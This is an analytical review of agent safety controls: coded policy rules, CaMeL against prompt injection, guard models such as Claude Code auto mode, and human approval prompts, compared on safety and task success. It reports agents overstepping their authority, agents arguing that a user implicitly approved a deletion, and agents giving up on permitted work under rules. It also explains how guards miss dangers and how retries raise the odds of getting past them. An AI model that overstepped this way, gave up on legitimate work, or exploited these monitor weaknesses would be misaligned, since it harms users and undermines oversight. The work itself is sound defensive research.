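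Some of the airline gain may also come from tasks that call for a refusal, where a blocked cancellation can count as a success even though the agent wrongly attempted it. That benefits the airline, but it doesn't show that the agent got better at helping customers with legitimate requests.

With only 50 tasks, the experiment could easily miss a real drop in performance of a few points, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may detect only large effects. Both models are now old, the users were simulated, and all three agents had short lists of tools.

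Newer models give broadly similar results. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, which checks each tool call against coded rules and the history of the conversation. Across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, average success on the airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. Almost all of the gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked something, where success rose by about 31 points. GPT-5.2 gained the most, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. On retail tasks the average rose by only about a point. The checks added less than 7% to the typical running time.

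Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on the airline tasks. Coded rules raised task success from 39% to 54% for Qwen3-235B, which often made forbidden changes. A smaller model that rarely broke the policy gained nothing. If this holds generally, the gain in task success will shrink as models get better at following instructions, and the remaining reason to use coded rules will be that they make certain rare and expensive mistakes impossible.

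### Rules in the prompt can make an agent give up

Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, found a much larger drop in task success with rules that appeared only in the prompt. Six models had to reach a green square on a four-by-four grid. Some runs added a top-priority safety rule, such as never stepping on red tiles. In one layout, red tiles blocked the direct path but left a clear detour. Average success there fell from 80% without the rule to 14% with it.

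The drop varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking obeyed the rules in 97% of its runs, but its success rate fell from over 80% to 20% on tasks where a permitted route existed. OpenAI's o4-mini never broke a rule and still succeeded about 40% of the time. When the rule and the goal seemed to conflict, many agents repeated moves without making progress. Potham also found that some models looked obedient only because they were incompetent. Llama 4 Scout broke the rule against picking up a blue key less often than Llama 4 Maverick, largely because it was bad at picking things up.

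This was a pilot study of 2025 models on a toy problem, with ten runs per model in each condition. Current models would probably find the detour more often. Still, the study shows that a rule can make an agent less useful without blocking any legitimate action. Enforcing the rule in code might have worked better, because an agent that gets an error when it tries to step on a red tile learns something about the route, but Potham didn't test that.

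Coded rules can also block permitted actions. In tests by Kang and colleagues, ToolGuard halved the number of permitted airline changes that went through, possibly because its checks had too little information. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), ToolGuard's generated code has no access to the conversation, so it can't check whether the agent followed the required process, such as asking the customer to confirm.

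### CaMeL and the price of a guarantee

Rules that protect against malicious instructions reduce usefulness more. An agent that reads email or web pages may obey text written by an attacker, such as "forward this file to the following address". Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind and others, tries to make such attacks fail by design.

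*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. A privileged model receives the request but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarized and emails the result to that colleague. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. An attacker's instruction in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add a second email to the program.

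According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, CaMeL can check these tags against a security policy and, for example, block a call that would send private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

The usual test is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, plus attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a re-run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Two systems with less strict designs, Progent and SecureClaw, each completed 59. Attacks succeeded 24 times against Progent and 4 times against SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison themselves and had to adapt CaMeL to their set-up, so CaMeL's score may be too low.

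CaMeL's policy checks account for part of its loss in task performance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching the checks on halved CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent, Randori, always enforces its rules and did about as well as CaMeL with the checks off. Attacks on Randori succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in teams of agents, without policy checks. On a set of industrial tasks, average success fell by 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Their extended version, multi-CaMeL, stops an agent from passing untrusted text to another agent as if it were an instruction. It lowered average success by another 3.2 points, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, attacks succeeded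 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

But most of that protection went to older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result does not show immunity, because determined attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model they have tried. A company with a strong model therefore accepts CaMeL's restrictions in exchange for protection against attacks that these tests barely capture. This may be sensible for an agent that can move money, but it is harder to justify for one that drafts meeting summaries.

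### Why the costs differ so much

How broad the tasks are probably matters most. An airline agent has few tools, so a company can forbid the wrong actions without blocking most of the right ones. CaMeL's privileged model must write its whole program before it has seen any data, so the program has to handle results that the model can't look at. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add descriptions of what every tool returns.

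Planning ahead gets much harder on open-ended work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for agents operating a computer average 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has tasks that change as the agent works and data that contains both helpful and malicious instructions. Nearly all the defences that had looked almost perfect on earlier benchmarks struggled there. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), Li and colleagues measured no successful attacks and no completed tasks with CaMeL on this benchmark, for any model they tried. CaMeL needs policies written for each set of tasks, so the result may partly reflect missing policies.

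The wording of a rule can matter as much as the decision to enforce one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compares two policies on AgentDojo, both enforced by FORGE with GPT-4o. One forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, and it reduced success on ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 33.2%. The other checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from, so the agent can still pay a bill after reading an email. Success under this policy was 62.5%. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under either policy, compared with 14.1% with neither, so the stricter policy lowered task success by nearly 30 more points for almost no extra protection.

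How much a block reduces task success also depends on what the agent is told afterward. From reading their transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest that explaining a block keeps the agent from stopping at a wrong answer and lets it try a permitted action instead. Sankar and colleagues tested the effect of explanations on customer-service tasks with five small Qwen models. Without coded rules, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. When the code reported only that a call had not run, success fell to 68.9%, a significant drop. When the code also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the rate without coded rules.

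The explanations reduced repeated attempts at blocked calls and raised the number of blocked actions that the agent later got right from 34 to 48. Those 48 are still only 9% of blocked actions, and the improvement in overall success over a bare refusal could be due to chance.

Software can sometimes correct an agent's failed call. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 calls that had failed because of a wrong value and searched for a similar call that the rules would allow. They found one for 88, most often by sending a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, so nobody knows how many more tasks they would have completed.

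An explanation doesn't help an agent if the rules leave it no permitted way to reach its goal. Sankar and colleagues also ran their system on tasks from several industries, with an agent that could read a customer's records but not change them. Success on ordinary tasks dropped from 53.1% to 12.5%, while the success rate of attacks typed directly to the agent fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. In telecoms, where the ordinary tasks rarely required a change, success stayed at about 75%. A review that approves an agent only for reading can therefore leave its success on ordinary tasks unchanged or nearly eliminate it, depending on what customers ask for. A company can easily estimate the effect by counting how many past requests ended in a change to a record.

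Badly built rules can also block the right action. Zhang and colleagues had a model turn the airline's written policy into code, and a later audit found that the code treated a switch from JFK to LaGuardia, two New York airports, as a change of destination. Before they corrected it, the code would have refused a customer's valid request. Even after the audit, the code stopped one agent from changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket because the agent had not yet upgraded the cabin. That refusal was correct under the policy, and the agent only needed to do the upgrade first.

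### What code cannot check

Hong and colleagues found 33 requirements that none of their six kinds of rule could enforce. Some were about manner, such as a medical assistant staying neutral. Others banned made-up information or set an order for the conversation, such as asking for the traveller's details before asking about the trip. The rest relied on common sense. For example, the airline's agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. Unlike a person, a line of code can't tell whether "This delay ruined my weekend, so what are you going to do about it?" counts as asking.

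A company can replace such a requirement with a cruder one that code can check. Hong and colleagues give the example of blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". The agent would then never offer money unprompted, but a customer who asked in a normal sentence would get nothing either. Rules that search for keywords have a milder form of this problem. *PolicyGuard* criticises the published airline policy of FORGE, which it calls by its earlier name, PCAS, because some of the rules look for words from a fixed list, which a paraphrase can avoid.

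Rules that depend on judgement can do harm if code enforces a mistaken judgement. Zhang and colleagues also tested their approach on PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when to act. A smaller model did worse when the software's interpretation of the text was enforced than when the model had only the conversation. Showing the agent the record and letting it decide worked best.

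Checks written in code also work less well for long procedures. In the telecoms policy that Kang and colleagues studied, 54% of the requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with under 5% in the airline policy. Much of the telecoms work is diagnosing faults and instructing customers, which may not change any record that code could check. A separate model that tracked the procedure and gave the agent its next step raised success from 38.4% to 86.6%. A guard model can similarly judge meaning, though it makes mistakes that code wouldn't.

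Code that checks tool calls also misses harm caused by what an agent says. In the customer-service and travel tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks aimed at the agent's reply rather than its actions succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the rules on and 41.0% without them. A medical agent that overlooks a patient's allergy in its advice can seriously harm the patient without calling any tool.

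## Models that check an agent's actions before they run

A guard model can use meaning and context that coded rules miss, but it also blocks some harmless actions and lets some dangerous ones through. How much this reduces the agent's usefulness depends on how often the guard is wrong and, probably even more, on what the agent does after a block.

### How the guard in Claude Code works

Anthropic has published both the design and the error rates of auto mode, the automatic checking in its coding agent. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, the guard that checks the agent's actions ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fixed rules let the agent read and search files without a check, since this can't change anything. The guard judges actions that could do real damage.

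For each action it checks, the guard receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. The software removes the explanations because an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and this could lead the guard to allow it. It removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them, for example on a web page. The agent still reads these results, so a separate check scans them first and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to take over the agent.

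Anthropic also tested the guard with more and less input. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching agents that overstepped. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Even in the chosen design, if the user never named a particular job on a server, the guard can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

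The guard compares each action with more than twenty default rules, including rules on irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside the company and switching off logging. It then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action. It interprets authorisation narrowly. In one incident, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the job might have belonged to someone else.

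The check has two stages. In the fast stage, the model gets an instruction to err towards blocking and outputs a single token (a word or piece of a word) that means block or allow. An allowed action runs immediately. If the fast stage flags an action, the model gets the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the fast stage, so the model rarely does this slower reasoning.

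The reasoning stage reviews only actions that the fast stage blocked, and it can overturn those blocks. Adding it can therefore only reduce false blocks and increase missed dangers. Anthropic measured both effects.

| Error | Test actions | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False blocks | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed dangers | 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
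| Missed dangers | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most important figure for safety and also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

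In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to the agent overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the guard's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

Error rates also depend heavily on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. Auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions, and its guard blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it judged.

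OpenAI has a similar feature called Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies any action that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the closed-off environment where Codex works. OpenAI designed it to block much the same things, such as leaks of private data, searches for passwords and irreversible destructive actions.

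### What the error rates mean over a long session

Even a false-block rate of 0.4% adds up because agents take many actions. If the guard checks 100 harmless actions in a session and its errors are independent, the chance that it allows all of them is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of such sessions contain at least one false block. Without the reasoning stage, only about one session in 7,000 (0.915¹⁰⁰) would have no false blocks, and the average session would have 8.5, which would make the agent too frustrating to use.

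Real errors are probably not independent. If a project has an unusual set-up, the guard may block the same harmless command every time, and nothing in other projects. Fewer than a third of sessions would then have a false block, but those sessions would have several.

The share of blocks that are justified depends on how often agents do dangerous things. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the guard would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 (0.4%) of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 83 of the 483 blocks, or about 17%, would be justified. With the fast stage alone, about 1% of blocks would be justified.

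If one action in 100 were dangerous, 68% of the blocks would be justified, but if it were one in 10,000, only 2% would be. So the same guard will look worse to its users as agents attempt fewer dangerous actions. A user who finds that five out of six blocks were mistakes might reasonably conclude that the guard is useless, even though it stops most dangerous actions.

### Why recovery matters more than the false-block rate

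When auto mode blocks an action, the agent keeps running. It receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic reports that a false block leads to one retry and that the agent usually finds an alternative.

Let *f* be the false-block rate, *r* the chance that the agent recovers from a false block, and *n* the number of actions in a session. The chance that a false block ruins the session is 1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. If *f* is 0.4%, *n* is 100 and the agent never recovers, this chance is 33%. Halving the false-block rate lowers it to 18%. If the rate stays at 0.4% but the agent recovers from 90% of false blocks, the chance falls to 4%, the same as with a tenfold cut in false blocks.

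However, Anthropic doesn't quantify "usually", and recovery isn't guaranteed. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a coding agent with 15 guardrails learned from earlier failures. Three reviewers judged 300 of its runs and found that in 55 (18%), the guardrails kept the agent from doing some legitimate work. The main remaining problem was that the agent gave up on work it could still have done safely.

Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If a guard misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three versions of a forbidden action has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. The real figure is probably lower, because a guard that blocks one version will probably block similar ones. Unlimited retries would still be a bad idea. Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and ends the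 process if no user is present.

The limit of 20 blocks could end long jobs even when the agent has done nothing dangerous. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, such an agent would reach it after about 5,000 checked actions on average. A typical session today has far fewer, but a company that leaves agents running for days might reach the limit.

Claude Code also lets an agent hand part of its work to a second agent. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so a forbidden task could look authorised. The guard therefore checks the task at the handoff and reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first.

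### Comparing guards on safety and usefulness together

A guard's error rates don't show how well an agent performs with the guard in place. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DreamGuard* by connecting seven guards, one at a time, to the same GPT-5.1 agent with simulated tools. The agent faced 100 security cases, of which 48 could lead to a harmful action and 52 were harmless. The table gives the results without a guard and with six of the seven.

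| Guard | Unsafe cases handled safely (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 (18.75%) | 49 (94.23%) |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 (31.25%) | 47 (90.38%) |
| SafePred | 20 (41.67%) | 35 (67.31%) |
| GuardAgent | 24 (50.00%) | 40 (76.92%) |
| TRACES | 27 (56.25%) | 47 (90.38%) |
| TS-Guard | 32 (66.67%) | 47 (90.38%) |
| DreamGuard | 35 (72.92%) | 47 (90.38%) |

DreamGuard beats SafePred on both safety and usefulness, since it handled 15 more unsafe cases safely and the agent completed 12 more harmless tasks. On these results, no company should choose SafePred over DreamGuard, however much or little it worries about harm. Most of the usefulness lost with SafePred here was unnecessary for safety, although critics often treat such losses as unavoidable.

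When neither guard is better on both measures, the choice depends on how bad a harmful action is. With GuardAgent, the agent handled nine more unsafe cases safely than with AgentDoG-1.5, but completed seven fewer harmless tasks. If those were the only two options, GuardAgent would be the better choice when preventing a harmful action is worth more than 7/9 as much as completing a harmless task.

The same calculation for DreamGuard against no guard gives 26 more cases handled safely for two lost tasks, but nearly half of the test cases were dangerous. If one task in 1,000 were dangerous instead, then over 100,000 tasks DreamGuard would prevent about 54 harmful outcomes and lose about 3,800 harmless tasks. For the guard to be worthwhile, preventing one harm would have to be worth about 71 completed tasks. It could easily be worth that much for an agent with access to payments or patient records,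 but a company whose agent tidies spreadsheets might do better without the guard.

These numbers are small, and the difference of two harmless tasks could easily be chance. Only three unsafe cases separate DreamGuard from TS-Guard, and Lin and colleagues built DreamGuard themselves. In their other tests, on recorded runs, DreamGuard raised a false alarm on 3.7% of the safe runs from the benchmark that supplied its training data, and on 9.8% to 29.4% of those from three other benchmarks with the same settings. A company that buys a guard should therefore test it on its own agent's work before relying on the published figures.

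DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds, depending on the benchmark. Over 100 checked actions, SafePred would add about 12 to 32 minutes of waiting.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some guards do much worse than others because many lean too far towards judging actions either safe or unsafe. AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, an earlier relative of one of the guards above, correctly judged 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had the opposite problem, correctly judging 98.9% of safe actions but only 22.2% of unsafe ones.

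Zheng and colleagues trained their own guard to correct for this. Their training method gives more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the guard is currently judging less accurately. With this guard, an agent completed 90.7% of the ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 85.3% for a guard trained without the reweighting. Attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time, up from 0.9%. This is another sign that better design can recover some of the lost usefulness, in this case with a small loss of safety.

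On AgentDojo and AgentDyn together, the guard cut the rate of successful attacks by 77.3% and reduced usefulness by only 2.8 points compared with no guard. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. None of the other guards tested did clearly better on AgentHarm. Because the loss of usefulness varied so much between settings, a single figure for it would be misleading.

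### Guards that predict consequences

Some harm comes from a series of steps that each look routine. An agent might find an internal file, move it into a workspace folder and then create a public link to that folder. A guard that judges each action by itself may miss the leak, so some newer guards try to predict what an action will lead to. DreamGuard does this with a small network that keeps a running summary of the session, while SafePred uses a language model to forecast the consequences.

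In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology found that predicting the results of an agent's actions was often not an improvement. They used a language model to make the forecasts. In one condition, the agent received the forecast as advice and could ignore it. In another, the forecast acted as a gate, and the agent had to revise any action that it marked as risky. The study covered four agents on digital office-type work and simulated household tasks. The table shows the scores for the digital tasks, out of 100.

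| Agent's model | Safety: no forecast | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

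Advice made two of the four agents less safe, while the gate raised all four safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points. With the gate, however, GLM's completion score fell by more than eight points and GPT's by almost five. Gemini's completion score barely fell, but its safety score also rose the least.

On the household tasks, the gate helped only Gemini, whose share of tasks with a confirmed safe success rose from 20.4% to 33.0%. That share fell for the other three models, though only slightly for two of them. Completion dropped by about four points for every model except Qwen, where it stayed the same.

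The gate also increased the average number of tokens used per task, from about 135,000 to 850,000 (6.3 times as many) on the digital tasks and roughly threefold on the household tasks. Companies usually pay by the token, so the budget for one digital task with this kind of gate would pay for about six without it.

Part of the explanation is that the forecasts weren't very good, especially several steps ahead. A forecaster could have high overall accuracy because most actions are safe, and still miss many of the risky ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the safety gains remained when they deliberately corrupted the forecasts. If a wrong forecast helps about as much as a right one, part of the benefit may come from interrupting the agent and making it think again, which a guard that needs much less computation could also do.

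The study used general language models as forecasters, by default the same model as the agent. The results may not carry over to DreamGuard's small trained network, which works differently and takes very little compute to run. The case against predictive guards therefore applies mostly to slow ones that need a lot of compute.

### Guiding an agent instead of just refusing

Most guards can only allow an action or block it, but refusing to act isn't always safe or useful. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that steers a car towards an obstacle at high speed, where doing nothing causes a crash.

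Pandya and colleagues' guard replaces a dangerous action with a safe one. It needs a measure of the distance to disaster, such as how far a customer's bank balance is above their monthly living costs. For each proposed action, the guard estimates the smallest this distance would ever get if the agent took the action and then did everything possible to stay safe. If that distance is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guard substitutes its own. In simulations of driving, online shopping and driver assistance, they found that this was both safer and better for task performance than blocking alone. The method requires a clear measure of failure, and it isn't obvious what that would be for an agent that, for example, answers customer complaints.

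A less ambitious option is to tell the agent what was wrong and let it try again. In *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, the guard gives a short reason whenever it blocks an action, and the agent gets a fixed number of attempts to propose another.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested how much such guidance helps an agent under attack. Their guard can let a plan proceed, refuse it, or send it back with written feedback so that the agent drops the harmful part and keeps the rest. The tests combined ordinary user tasks with attackers' instructions, placed in either the user's request or a tool's results. The figures below are averages over four agents.

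| Set-up | Task success, attack in request | Task success, attack in tool result | Attack success, attack in request | Attack success, attack in tool result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guard | 15.4% | 41.5% | 79.9% | 69.0% |
| Guard before training to give guidance | 26.3% | 26.5% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Guard after training to give guidance | 64.5% | 72.7% | 13.0% | 7.8% |

The untrained guard had the same three options but mostly refused. Training it to send plans back for revision more than doubled task success, but the trained guard let through somewhat more attacks. Agents rarely got stuck in a loop. When the guard asked for a revision, it reached a final verdict on the agent's next attempt 93.4% of the time.

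The same experiments show that a guard's usefulness on harmless tasks is a poor guide to its usefulness under attack. In the test by Lin and colleagues, TS-Guard was one of the better guards, and the agent using it still completed 90% of the harmless tasks. In the test by Sun and colleagues, which used an older Qwen model as the agent, task success with TS-Guard was below 2%. The agents differed, but I expect the difference in tasks was the main reason for the gap.

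Every task in the tests by Sun and colleagues contained an attack, so a guard that blocked the contaminated plan also stopped the user's legitimate task.

Guidance improves task completion less for agents that already do well without a guard. When the attack was in a tool result, GPT-5.1 completed 70.4% of the tasks with no guard and 72.8% with guidance, though successful attacks fell from 27.4% to 11.4%. Sun and colleagues built the guard they tested. Each revision slows the agent.

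Outside such attacks, a guard may reduce task completion so little that guidance has nothing to recover. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own guard by running four models through 400 scenarios that called for tools. Without the guard, the agents took an unsafe action in 10.6% of runs. Checking tool calls first reduced this to 7.7%, and guidance after a block reduced it to 7.1%. The difference between those two rates is well within chance. Task completion stayed between 70% and 71.3% throughout.

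Explaining a block can even lower an agent's task success. When Sankar and colleagues tested coded rules, four of the five models succeeded more often with an explanation than with a bare refusal, but the largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each task ran only once per condition, so the drop may be noise. Still, a company can't assume that more feedback will help its agent.

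## Asking a person to approve each action

Agent software first relied on the user to check an agent's actions, a job that guard models later took over. Before the agent runs a command or cancels a booking, the software pauses it and shows a permission prompt, which describes the action and lets the user approve or refuse it. Often the user can also tell the software to stop asking about that kind of action. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026.

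In principle, users have an advantage over any guard because they know what they meant to authorise. Anthropic's guard misses dangers mostly when it misjudges what the user authorised. But users' knowledge of what they meant only helps if they apply it when a prompt appears.

### Why compliance staff favour prompts

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the "human in the loop" to three older practices. In aviation a person steps in to prevent accidents, in autonomous weapons a person authorises the serious actions, and in machine learning people's corrections train the system. Someone who approves an agent's actions may be doing all three jobs at once. Governance frameworks call for people to make the final decisions in high-risk systems, and consultancies recommend human oversight to keep somebody accountable.

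Prompts also appeal to reviewers for practical reasons. A company can switch them on without writing any rules, and they cover tools whose dangers nobody has listed. They leave a record that a particular employee agreed to a particular action, which can also shield the company from blame. The employee usually has no published error rate, so a reviewer who reads that a guard model missed 17% of real dangerous actions may prefer human approval simply because nobody has measured how many the humans miss.

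### What the waiting costs

Answering an approval prompt takes little time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds doing so, or about eight seconds per prompt. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. At eight seconds each, 100 prompts would take about 13 minutes.

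The larger drawback is that the agent stops until somebody answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user whose agent asks about every command can't start a large task and walk away. If the first prompt appears five minutes after the user goes to bed, the agent waits until morning. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. Anthropic selected this testimonial, but an unanswered prompt would stop an agent whether or not the customer's experience is typical.

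People using automatic checking produced about 25% more pull requests, but they may have been the heaviest users to begin with. This is the only figure for output lost to approval requests among users who stay at their desks. A company could get a more reliable figure by turning automatic checking on for randomly chosen teams.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic measured the missing human error rate in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

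The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while the guard model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, so the number that both or neither caught can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guard model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Guard model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
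| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Running a command only if both the guard and the person allowed it would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the guard alone. If each session had 50 prompts at eight seconds each, the testers would have spent about 117 hours to catch those six additional commands, or nearly 20 hours per command.

The person adds so little partly because the testers and the guard tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands the guard caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the guard's 116 misses instead of 6.

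The order of the checks also matters. If the testers had been given the final say on the 937 actions the guard blocked, and had decided as they did in the study, they would have approved 800 of them. People would probably do better in practice, where such prompts would be rarer and could carry a warning, but letting them overrule the guard could still remove most of its protection.

### How much of this is fatigue

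Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people must approve many actions. Anthropic's testers showed it, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The guard's refusal rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

But fresh testers still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions and regular breaks could not have helped people block much more than 17% of them. Part of the problem is probably that a dangerous action can look routine in a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports the paper covers. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to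 judge the action (some reports had both problems).

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it earns more when agents run for longer. The developer Simon Willison (2026), writing the day after the announcement, accepted that automatic checking is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that the guard still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

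The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects and a command that wipes a test environment harms nobody they know. This probably made people look worse than they are, but their true catch rate would have to be about 6.5 times the measured one to match the guard's. At three times the measured rate, they would still catch only 41%.

The choice of commands may matter more. These were obviously dangerous, so a person had no special knowledge to contribute. The guard does much worse when the danger depends on what the user intended. It missed 81% of dangerous actions in the deliberately ambiguous tasks of Ji and colleagues, and people might add more than six catches on such tasks. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the study compares the two checks only on missed dangers.

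The rate for people was much higher in Yan's experiment. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these. They were stricter about the serious ones, with 88% letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% letting it announce the trip publicly. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

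Several things could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third involved overreach, so participants had reason to stay alert. The two studies also measure different failures. Some users would be glad to have the lounge pass even though they didn't ask for it, but nobody wants the agent to run a clearly dangerous command.

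Yan also tested a popular remedy, letting users write the rules in advance. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them as prompts. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Overall, the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than plain approval. This may be because people relax after setting up their own controls, but Yan's data can't confirm it.

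### What users do in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve without reading, because if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do read at least the plans.

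Users also avoid prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, and by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, for example, which in practice lets the agent do nearly anything.

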